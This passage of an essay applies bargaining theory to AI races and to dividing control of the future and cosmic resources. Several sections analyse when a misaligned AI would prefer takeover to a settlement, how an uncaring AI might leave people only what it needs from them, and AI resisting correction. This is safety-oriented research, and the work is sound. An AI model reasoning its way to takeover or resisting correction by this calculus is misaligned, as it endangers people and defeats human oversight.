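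These cases don't show how often sharing works. People remember Andorra and Pheasant Island because they are unusual, and many arrangements that collapsed within a few years have left little trace. Rivals who agree to share something may already have been less likely to fight over it, like the students who paid for a coin toss and then kept to the result.

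## Is control of the future a single prize?

The main reason to think that control of the future is a single prize is that an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could take back anything it had promised its rivals. Most rivals who shared something valuable had a stronger power above them or were strong enough to punish each other, but this actor would have no stronger power above it and no rival able to punish it. The main reason to doubt that control is a single prize is that it includes several things, such as armed force, law-making and the use of resources, which different parties could hold. Which view is right depends largely on how suddenly one actor could pull ahead.

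### Promises from a party that nobody can challenge

In the bargaining model, a party can be sure of keeping only as much as its rival would lose by fighting for it. Suppose A is certain to win a war, but the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A then gains nothing by attacking as long as B holds a fifth or less. But a decisive strategic advantage would probably also make victory less destructive. If B's resistance could destroy only a hundredth of the prize, B could be sure of keeping only a hundredth, and could keep more only as long as A allowed it.

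B might hope to catch up, but value lock-in would rule that out. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such an advantage is relative, so a technology that could have been used to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes how AI could make a regime permanent. Human rulers die, and their successors may change course. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and reload the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. A ruler wouldn't need this technology from the start. In one of the paper's examples, a dictator secures power for ten years, uses that time to find ways to stay for another twenty, and gets access to artificial general intelligence before the twenty years are up. According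 to the paper, some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

The same stability could protect B, because an AI system that never changed its goals could also keep a promise forever. But B would first have to confirm that keeping the promise was one of those goals.

A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, infers from the winner-take-all view that if the winner's monopoly has no foreseeable end, each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system just to stop the other from launching first.

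### How large a shift in power leads to war?

B may also attack before A gets that far, because it has a reason to fight now if waiting would make A much stronger. Disputes over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights can create the same incentive.

Powell's condition for such a war compares what a very patient B can expect from fighting now with the most that A would leave it later. If Δ is the expected rise in A's chance of winning, B prefers to fight when

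(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

This simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. B attacks if it would lose more from the shift than the war would destroy. The condition does not depend on B's current chance of winning, 1 − p.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning that makes B attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
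| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 50% | No rise is large enough |

For example, suppose that war would destroy a tenth of the prize and A's chance of winning is now 0.6. Fighting now is worth 0.36 to B. If A's chance is about to rise to 0.70, B can get up to 0.37 by waiting. If A's chance is about to rise to 0.75, B can get at most 0.325 by waiting, so B attacks.

The last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because the condition assumes that a war would be just as destructive after the shift. If A could later win with almost no damage, B would get almost nothing by waiting and might prefer even a very destructive war now. The prospect of nuclear war could still deter B if such a war would leave B worse off than surrender.

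The speed of the shift matters too. Suppose that A's chance of winning a war rises evenly from 0.6 to 1, that war would always destroy a tenth of the prize, and that both sides value each year 5 per cent less than the one before. If the rise takes seven years or more, A can keep the peace by leaving the whole prize with B in the meantime. If it takes six years or less, that isn't enough to compensate B, so B attacks at the start.

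Better information doesn't solve this problem. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of Hitler's aims, because it was learning that he was an adversary it would rather fight than accommodate. Similarly, a state might be more likely to attack a rival's AI project if it became certain that the project would succeed.

### Why land is easier to divide

A concession can shift the balance of power. Powell discusses a later model by Fearon in which each piece of territory makes its new owner stronger. The two sides never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, even though the conceding side knows that more demands will follow. Each new demand leaves that side no worse off than if it fought, so it keeps conceding a little at a time.

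War becomes possible when one side's power jumps, as it might when that side gains a mountain pass. If the side demanding territory also sets the terms, it takes everything the parties save by avoiding war. Between patient rivals, a jump of any size can then cause a war. If the side giving way sets the terms, it keeps those savings, so only a jump larger than d/(1 − d) is sure to cause a war. If d is 0.1, that threshold is again about 11 percentage points. Powell considers jumps this large less plausible for territory.

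They seem more plausible for armed force and advanced AI. A province adds something to its owner's strength, but armed force largely determines who would win, so a party that trades most of its forces for land or money becomes less able to keep what it receives. Advanced AI could strengthen a military in many areas at once. If it also sped up AI research, a small advantage could become a large one before the parties could bargain again.

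A trained AI model is in one way easier to share than land, because both sides can have a copy. But copying it doesn't settle who has more computers to run it on, or who will build the next model.

### Could the race destroy the prize?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. The owner, he wrote, could build robot factories and then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States had to develop superintelligence before China did.

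In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and conclude that a race to build it would be self-defeating. Superintelligence would give such an advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and overcame nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep pace through their own projects or intervene in time.

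But if superintelligence would be decisive, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories before the leader finished, hoping to keep the war limited. In Powell's terms, a limited war means a low d, so even a small expected shift in power could start one. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

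Powell's condition also covers the advantage of striking first. Suppose attacking first raises a party's chance of winning by f, while being attacked first lowers it by f. A party that negotiates instead of attacking lets its rival strike first, so its chance of winning may be 2f lower than if it had attacked. When d is 0.1 and 2f is more than 11 percentage points, at least one side will prefer to attack under any division.

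Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to understand the stakes, they could believe they might win, or the state could keep its progress secret. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of this size. Spies might also steal the results, which would leave the leader with no decisive advantage.

Even the state that won the race might not gain control of the future. Katzke and Futerman argue that progress fast enough to give one state a decisive lead would also leave it little time to learn how to control its AI system. If the state did keep control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other citizens as the state had over its rivals, making a successful coup far more likely.

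Powell shows that a struggle for power at home can also lead to war abroad. In the running example, with p at 0.6 and d at 0.2, suppose whichever party is out of power in A gets 20 per cent of what A receives, and the governing party keeps the rest. A's government has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power after a peaceful settlement, but a 90 per cent chance after winning a war. It will then reject any settlement that gives A less than 0.71, although B will concede at most 0.68. If the party out of power were guaranteed 40 per cent, A's government would accept as little as 0.56, so a larger guarantee can make a peaceful settlement possible.

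Katzke and Futerman propose that nobody take the prize. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. But this depends on racing alone being worth so little. If it were worth 11, each state would do better to race whatever the other did. Katzke and Futerman think that war, loss of control and the damage to democracy keep the value low, but a government that was confident it could avoid all three would disagree.

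### Dividing control into parts

Governments already divide control of a country. In the United States, Congress, the president and the courts each have powers that limit the others. Rivals could similarly divide control of the future, although each part has its own weakness.

| Part of control | How rivals could divide it | What could undo the division |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Forces of similar strength, or an enforcer that neither side commands | One side's technology improves much faster |
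| Territory | Each side governs its own part | One part gives its owner power over the rest |
| Law-making | Separate laws for each group, with a few common rules | Somebody gains sole power over the common rules |
| Resources | Fixed shares of energy, computing power or material | One side turns its share into weapons |
| Policy questions | Each side decides what matters most to it | Both care most about the same question |
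| Time | Turns, expiry dates or delays | Whoever is in power becomes impossible to remove |

Dividing control can be better for both sides than drawing lots for all of it. Suppose the rivals, A and B, disagree about how to treat digital minds and how to use the resources of space. A places 70 per cent of the value on space and 30 per cent on digital minds, while B does the reverse. If each decides the question it cares about more, both get 0.7, which is more than either could expect from war or a lottery in the running example. But if both placed 90 per cent of the value on the same question, whichever side gave way on it would get only 0.1 and would rather fight.

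Control of armed force could easily become that question, because a party with all of it can take everything else. To prevent this, the rivals would need to keep their forces balanced or give an enforcer power over both. The enforcer would be a singleton, but it would not have to impose a single set of values. It could stop anyone from seizing power while each group kept its own territory, laws and resources. The rivals could also create it by agreement rather than by conquest. The stability that *Beyond Existential Risk* describes could then permanently preserve this division rather than a dictatorship.

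Whoever gives the enforcer its orders could still gain control of everything. Human armies offer some protection against this because soldiers can refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system would similarly need moral or constitutional principles that take priority over its operators' instructions.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that different groups may well divide the resources of the future, perhaps by settling separate parts of space roughly in proportion to their power at the time. If holding a star system is much easier than taking one, this first division could last indefinitely. Within each group, people could also divide their resources between selfish and moral aims.

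The paper uses this possibility to challenge the idea that the future will be either extremely good or almost worthless. If only some groups used their resources in the best way, the result could fall anywhere in between. This argument is about how good the future could be, not which divisions rivals would accept. It also assumes that several groups still have power at the time of the division. If one of them already had a decisive strategic advantage, a division in proportion to power would give it nearly everything.

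Even an enforcer that prevents disaster can do more harm than good. In the paper's example, a world government eliminates a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the future 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. The expected value of the future falls from 99 to 95 per cent of what it would be with neither the risk nor the government.

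The paper also suggests ways to postpone permanent decisions. Treaties on digital rights and space resources could require regular renewal, and governments could temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources beyond Earth. These delays, like the freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica, would work only if no one became strong enough in the meantime to ignore them.

The public dispute of November 2026 over human control of AI was also framed as all or nothing. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a clash over "surrendering human free will". However, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it do more of their work.

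### How likely is a winner-take-all outcome?

The leading AI developers score close together on public measures of capability. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, October 2026) reported scores from an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

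Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis index to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

The gap between countries has been larger on average. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent.

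These figures may understate the real leads. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with unpublished questions.

A lead of a few months is also a larger gap in ability when progress is fast. The frontier on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, which suggests the frontier has recently been rising faster, by about 24 points a year.

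A lead of a few months would probably have to grow to become decisive. AI could widen it by speeding up AI research. Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 90 per cent of its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But rivals can use AI in the same way, so the lead would grow only if the advantage from the leader's AI outweighed what rivals could copy, steal or discover for themselves.

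RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models this question for two competing blocs. Under some conditions, the follower imitates the leader and catches up, as Britain's rivals did after the Industrial Revolution. Under others, even a modest lead keeps growing, because the leader's AI might improve itself, gain better training data from wider use, or earn income that pays for more computers.

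The author's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports results for 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In 40 to 60 per cent of simulations, the leader ended up earning 100 times as much as the follower with the gap still growing; the share depended on the length of the initial lead and how easily the blocs could adjust their investment. Nearly all of these simulations involved AI that sped up its own development. Only 82 of the 4,000 reached this point through investment and wider use alone.

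These percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination of assumptions is. The model also measures income, not military power, and leaves out alliances and other countries, but it gives some idea of how quickly a leader could pull ahead. In simulations where AI improved itself, the leader typically took about ten years to reach the 100-fold gap, and sometimes only three. In the earlier example, B attacked if A's rise to certain victory would take six years or less. Income and the chance of winning a war are different things, but the slower simulations suggest that rivals might have time to reach a deal.

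On this evidence, a winner-take-all outcome is possible but doesn't look like the default. It would probably require AI to accelerate AI research so much that a lead of months became too large to close, and the leader would have to reach that point before its rivals could steal its work or stop it. A government could make this more likely by combining the models and computers of several companies, since the resulting national project might have a larger lead than any one company has now.

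Waiting for clear evidence would be risky for the side that is behind. In the RAND simulations, the follower could try to slow the leader's research and limit its access to computing power. When the follower did this with the leader already earning five times as much, it prevented a decisive advantage in more than 90 per cent of cases driven by investment and wider use, but in only 12 per cent of those driven by self-improving AI. Weaker measures taken earlier worked better than stronger ones taken later. The follower therefore has a reason to act before it knows whether the lead will last, and the leader may see its measures as an attack.

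## How much is a share of cosmic resources worth to each side?

Rivals who agree to divide cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond Earth that a spacefaring civilisation could use, give up the chance of having them all. How much of a sacrifice that is depends on what each would do with the rest. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) puts the number of stars within reach at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰, if no other civilisation is out there. Even a thousandth of the lower figure is thousands of times the number of stars in the Milky Way. That share would be many times what a party needs to give all its members a long and comfortable life, but a party that wants as many happy people as possible would value it at only a thousandth of the whole.

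### Satiable and linear values

The party that wants comfort has resource-satiable values, which a small share of the available resources can almost fully satisfy. The party that wants as many happy people as possible has resource-linear values, meaning that each additional unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last. Supporting twice as many people takes roughly twice the resources, so anyone who thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good will always have a use for more resources.

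The difference decides how good a chance of victory a party needs before it prefers to fight. Suppose winning everything is worth 1 to an AI system, a failed attempt is worth 0, and a settlement is worth c. The system does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above c. If people offer it 1 per cent of all resources and its values are linear, c is 0.01, so it does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of resources gives it everything it wants, c is 1, and even certain victory is no better than the settlement.

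Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly argued that an AI system's readiness to attack depends on how the outcome it expects from cooperating compares with the outcomes it expects from successful and failed aggression. Shulman suggested that if developers can't make AI robustly safe, they might reduce the danger by building systems that people could satisfy with few resources.

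Bostrom and colleagues also used the term "resource-satiable" for human values. For example, a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth would take only 5 per cent of world output if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its present size, or about six doublings. In a world that rich, how generous the people in charge are matters much less, as long as they are slightly generous. Once the cost of protecting farm animals is trivial, a planner will protect them if he or she cares about them even a tiny bit, but not otherwise. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity.

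They apply it only to values that others resist because of the resources required. A group that wants animal farming to end everywhere won't be content with a few galaxies where nobody farms animals.

### Two great powers at even odds

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an example with the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources today, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would control 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

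The example assumes logarithmic values, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. On that scale, 1 unit scores 0, 10 units score 1, and 10,000 units score 4. An even gamble between 1 unit and 10,000 units has an average score of 2, the same as 100 units. Each power should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and the split gives each of them 5,000. Matching the gamble for both powers takes only 200 units, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

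The odds don't have to be even for this to work. If the United States has a chance p of winning, its gamble scores 4p, while an even split of 5,000 units each scores about 3.7. It accepts the split if p is no more than about 92 per cent. The same holds for China, so both accept if the United States' chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

With other values, the result can be very different. The table shows how many guaranteed units would be as good as the gamble, still at even odds. The figure of 100 comes from Forethought, and the author calculated the others.

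| Values of both sides | Gamble is worth | Gamble is worth if fighting destroys 10% of the winner's prize | Effect of taking 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 | 95 | Far better than the gamble |
| Square root | 2,550 | 2,298 | About twice as many units as the gamble is worth |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | 4,500.5 | No gain unless fighting has a cost |
| Square (convex) | 7,071 | 6,364 | Worse than the gamble |
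| Satiated at 100 units | 50.5 | 50.5 | Both sides get all they want |
| Worthless below 6,000 units | A 50% chance of success | A 50% chance of success | Neither side gets anything it values |

For two powers that value resources linearly, the split is no better than the gamble unless fighting causes losses. If fighting destroys a tenth of the winner's prize, the split is worth about 500 units more to each power than the gamble. But both will accept an even split only if each power's chance of winning is between about 44 and 56 per cent. Outside that range, the stronger power will insist on more than half.

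The stake is indivisible for two powers that each need 6,000 of the 10,000 units. Even drawing lots is no better for them than war, because the winner of a war would still have 9,000 units, which is enough. If there were 12,000 units, an even split would satisfy both.

The figure of 100 units depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept its present 10 units, the gamble would be worth 316, and if it fell to a ten-thousandth of a unit, the gamble would be worth 1. If the loser were left with nothing, a power with logarithmic values would refuse the gamble unless it was certain to win, which is hard to believe of any real government. Logarithmic values are probably a reasonable guide to how people feel about getting richer but a poor guide to how they feel about being wiped out.

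Some evidence supports the first half of that. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites several studies in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and another in which using more resources often adds little to well-being in wealthy nations. Bostrom and colleagues think most people's appetite for power also falls off quickly. Most would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. But these claims are about ordinary people with ordinary incomes. The people who would negotiate over space have mostly spent their careers seeking power, and may want more of it than their citizens do.

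If the powers do have logarithmic values, they have a reason to settle early. They would gain 9,800 units from a deal at even odds, 6,016 at odds of 90 to 10, and only 879 at 99 to 1. Suppose the odds are even today and everyone expects news next year that will move them to 90 to 10 in favour of one side or the other. Whichever side the news favours, the two powers lose more than a third of their possible gain by waiting for it. Forethought shows that delay shrinks the expected gain whatever the starting odds. The stronger side may still be tempted to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

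Powers that value resources linearly have no such reason to settle early. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize, settling would gain them a combined 999 units, whatever their odds of winning. They would need another reason to settle early, such as a fear that war will become less destructive for the winner.

Forethought also warns that people who make early deals may sign away resources because they can't think what they would do with them, and later realise what they have lost. It suggests limiting how much anyone can commit at first, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual claim, and letting a trusted future AI model cancel deals that were plainly foolish when the parties made them. Great powers would also need a way to hold the winner to its promise.

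### Does growth bring rivals' goals together?

The engineer Eric Drexler makes a more hopeful argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. A "Paretotopian" outcome leaves almost everyone better off and almost no one worse off. Drexler considers whether a party dividing resources with a rival should accept 50 per cent or try for 90 per cent. If the total is fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss. If it grows by half, both can gain, but taking 90 per cent is still very tempting. If it grows a thousandfold, nearly all the benefit comes from getting a substantial share at all, and the difference between 50 and 90 per cent seems small by comparison. Trying for 90 per cent also risks a conflict that could destroy everything.

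It isn't obvious that this follows from logarithmic values, because on a logarithmic scale going from 50 to 90 per cent is worth the same however large the total is. Drexler notes this and replies that real people judge outcomes from their current position. Someone with an income of $100,000 a year would be much keener to double it than to receive $200 million a year instead of $100 million.

The argument does not depend on this psychology, because growth also increases what a greedy party has to lose. Suppose a party starts with half of everything and can either accept half of the enlarged total or try for 90 per cent, and that a failed attempt leaves it with what it had at the start. If it values resources logarithmically and the total grows by half, the attempt is worth making when the risk of failure is below 59 per cent. That threshold falls to 8 per cent if the total grows a thousandfold,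 and to 4 per cent if it grows a millionfold.

With linear values, the same thousandfold growth lowers the limit from 71 per cent to 44 per cent, and further growth lowers it no more. A party with linear values will still accept a 44 per cent risk of losing all the growth for a chance at 90 per cent of it, however large the total becomes. Drexler's argument therefore works very well for parties whose values flatten out, but hardly at all for parties with linear values.

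Timing also matters, because Drexler assumes that the rivals face, in effect, a single decision about a very large expansion. If they bargained afresh each time the total grew by half, and a failed grab cost only that round's growth, a party with logarithmic utility would accept a 59 per cent risk every time. The argument therefore requires rivals to foresee the whole expansion and settle it all at once. Growth also does little for people who mainly want to be richer than their neighbours, and Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

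Suppose one party has linear values and 100 units would completely satisfy the other. In Forethought's example, the linear party takes 9,900 units and the other takes 100, and both do much better than they would by gambling. The usual objection to hopes like Drexler's is that the linear party will want nearly everything, but here it can have nearly everything without a fight. Differences in values make a deal easier at this stage, and they also make other trades possible.

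After the bargain, the linear party still values the other side's 100 units as much as any other 100, so it will take them as soon as doing so would use up less than it gains. Drexler thinks a small holder could defend itself against a much richer neighbour. If that is wrong, the satiable party's bargain, though very good, may not last.

### When the stronger side needs no help

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how large a share of resources an AI would leave to people if it didn't care about them. In the model, people need at least a threshold share of one unit of resources to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on. If they get that much, the AI makes full use of what it keeps. If they get less, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction θ, which measures how independent the AI is of people.

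Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and θ is 0.6. An AI that takes everything produces 60 per cent of what it could produce with all the resources and full human support. If it leaves people 10 per cent, it produces 90 per cent. If it leaves them 5 per cent, it produces 57 per cent, less than if it left them nothing, because it gives up resources and gets no support in return. The same is true of any other share below the threshold. Leaving people any share from 10 to just under 40 per cent is better for the AI than taking everything, and 10 per cent is best.

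The largest share an uncaring AI will give for human help is 1 − θ, however capable it is. Once θ is above 0.9 in this example, the AI does best by leaving people nothing. Below that, whether people do well depends on how much they need. If AI makes resources twenty times as productive in human hands, 5 per cent of them is enough to restore the standard of living people had before AI. But an AI that bargains hard may give only the threshold share, which may be less than people need.

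Once the AI no longer needs people, they have two sources of protection left. They may still be able to damage what the AI values, in which case it will leave them a share worth up to as much as the damage they could do, as in the bargaining model. Or the AI may care about them. Mohseni represents care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on human welfare relative to its own goal. If the AI's goal is insatiable, the weight needed to protect people approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable, because it could do more for its own goal with each star it leaves to them. In the version of the model where the AI has all the bargaining power and resources are twenty times as productive in human hands, the required weight is 0.58 for an AI that can produce 10 units of its goal with all the resources, and 0.99 for one that can produce 1,000. Mohseni warns that such numbers depend on the units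 of measurement, but the required weight rises with capability whichever units are used.

If the AI's goal is satiable, the required weight never has to come close to 1. It also stays lower if people's ability to use resources improves as fast as the AI's. Mohseni accepts that the premise of insatiable goals could be false, so the most alarming result depends on what AI systems will want, which nobody yet knows.

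Satiable goals would not solve everything, either. People may want to keep the power to correct an AI as well as enough resources to live on. An AI with a modest goal could easily spare the resources but still resist correction, because correction might change its goal. In Mohseni's model, such an AI accepts correction only if it cares about people to some degree.

### What will AI systems want?

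*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes easily satisfied preferences from ambitious ones. An AI that only wants a high score for its current task is easy to satisfy, since its developers can give it one. An AI that wants a say in how its successors turn out, or cares about events far away or far in the future, is harder to satisfy. Redwood Research reports various signs that existing models seek rewards, and thinks that unintended preferences could quite plausibly be easy to satisfy.

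It also proposes a way to measure them, similar to the calculation for the two great powers. Developers would look for a payment that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Two conversations are very weak evidence, especially as the model had read the proposal first and may have thought that admitting to such preferences was unwelcome.

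Developers might instead try to influence how much an AI values additional resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that an AI with linear values and a 50 per cent chance of taking over would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe. It proposes training AI systems to value each further unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would prefer, say, $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. People could then pay even a badly aligned system not to rebel.

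How well this works depends on how strong the system is. The next table shows how many of 10,000 units an AI would value as much as an attempt to take over, if a failed attempt leaves it with 1 unit (author's own calculation). In the last column, the AI gets 90 per cent of its satisfaction from its first 100 units and 10 per cent from resources in general, without limit.

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Logarithmic | Linear | Satiated at 100 units | 90% satiable, 10% linear |
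|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1,001 | 11 | 12 |
| 50% | 100 | 5,001 | 51 | 56 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9,900 | 99 | 9,009 |

An AI with logarithmic values would accept a very small share of resources to keep the peace while it is weak or evenly matched, but when it is almost sure to win, it would require nearly as much as an AI with linear values. Only an AI with fully satiable values would accept a small share whatever its chance of winning. The most worrying case is an AI whose values are partly satiable and partly linear. Up to a 90 per cent chance of success, it is almost indistinguishable from the satiable AI, but then the share it requires jumps from 1 per cent of all resources to 90 per cent. Tests on systems that have no real prospect of taking over would probably miss the linear part of their values.

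Redwood Research worries about the same mixture of preferences for a different reason. Once the preferences that take few resources to satisfy are met, the ambitious ones could determine what the AI does next, though it would still risk losing its payments if its developers caught it acting on them. Redwood Research doesn't expect such payments to restrain systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

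Training for diminishing returns could also fail. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its writers was unsure whether superintelligent systems would stay reliably risk-averse in situations far from their training, but thought the chance was good enough for the training to be a useful line of defence. A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought such training necessary because, without it, even an AI with a modest goal could have an unlimited demand for resources. After finishing its task, it might use up the world's resources to become ever more certain that it had measured the result correctly.

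Competition may have the same effect. Mohseni considers AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If the caring variants leave people 5 per cent and a greedy one leaves nothing, the greedy variant takes over unless expected penalties take at least 5 per cent of its resources. The same reasoning should apply to variants that leave resources unused because they have enough. A population of mostly satiable systems could therefore become more linear without anybody intending it.

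People's values are probably mixed too. Wants for food, comfort and health can be fully met, but some moral aims have no limit, and a society that had met its ordinary wants would have only those aims left to spend resources on. If a government accepted a small share of space because its citizens already had everything they wanted, their descendants a few generations later might want much more.

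## Can side payments and moral trade compensate the side that gives way?

A side that gives up an indivisible stake may accept something else in return. Money or trade concessions can settle a dispute over an island if one side can offer enough. When the stake is control of the future, there may be nothing of similar worth outside it. Moral trade, an exchange that leaves each party better off by its own moral views, is then a better hope, because a party can offer promises about how it will use control in exchange for getting it.

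### Turning one dispute into a package

Issue linkage means settling several matters in one negotiation. It helps with an indivisible stake because the parties only have to divide the package as a whole. In the running example, war over the stake is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Suppose they also split trade revenue worth 0.8 equally, and war would not affect it. A could then take the whole stake and pay B between 0.32 and 0.40 from its half of the revenue. If the revenue totaled only 0.5, A could pay at most 0.25, and B would rather fight.

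Like Fearon, the Game Theory 101 course page *Issue Indivisibility* treats side payments as a reason indivisibility rarely matters in practice. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, show when such payments work. In their model, two states bargain over a policy and a payment at the same time. If each knows the other's values and alternatives, and neither is limited in what it can pay, they always reach the agreement with the greatest total value. Their relative power affects only the size of the payment.

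The same logic applies to a stake that must go entirely to one side. Suppose it is worth 1 to A but 2 to B, so that war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.64 to B. They do best if B takes the stake and pays A between 0.48 and 1.36. If A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 to 0.8, B should still take the stake but must pay at least 0.64. Both can also do better with a payment than by drawing lots. An even draw is worth 0.5 to A and 1 to B, while a sale at 0.75 is worth 0.75 to A and 1.25 to B.

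When payments are limited, the result no longer holds in every case. Kennard and colleagues find that if power is about to shift far enough, the states always go to war. Payments can even make a breakdown more likely when one state doesn't know how good the other's alternative to a deal is. A state that can offer only policy concessions may be generous if it gives up little by making them. Once it can also offer money, a deal is worth more to it, but it may also have to give up more to improve its offer, so it may take a greater risk of refusal.

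States do make side payments. In 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies, and the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year in exchange for keeping them. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compared successful and failed alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 and found that offering to link the alliance to trade substantially raised the chance of agreement. But states discussing an alliance presumably already share some interests, so the effect may be weaker between enemies.

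Linkage has also helped settle who controls territory. Musgrave (2010) examines the Nixon administration's linkages, including the one between returning Okinawa to Japan and a deal on textiles. Okinawa had to go to one country or the other, but the two governments could limit textile exports to any level.

A rival may still see linkage as pressure. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known linkage proposals, a country seemed to be using its power in one area to get its way in others. They argued that linkage could also serve both sides' interests. But Carraro and Marchiori (2004) report in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that early writers on linkage stressed that it makes negotiations more costly.

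### Trade between moral opponents

The experiments with Israelis and Palestinians suggest that offering money can backfire when people regard the stake as sacred. Moral trade is a different kind of payment, which Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, points out that moral trade depends on differences that people usually see as a barrier to dealing with each other.

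In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, which fights poverty, so they agree to give it the whole $2,000 instead. Each thinks this does more good than the original plan, though neither has changed their mind about guns.

The deal can work even if the two sides planned to give different amounts. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each and leave his other $9,000 with the gun control charity. They can also disagree about whose campaign works better. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then expect the two $1,000 donations to have the same net effect as giving $500 to gun rights alone. She should accept the deal if she thinks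 a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her own campaign. Rivals in an arms race are in a similar position, since much of what each spends only offsets what the other spends.

The main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Rebecca has to know that Christopher gave the money to Oxfam, and that he would otherwise have given it to the gun control charity. Ord thinks that receipts or deposits can deal with the first worry, but that contract law can do nothing about the second. A website called Repledge planned to match opposing political donations before the 2012 American election, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

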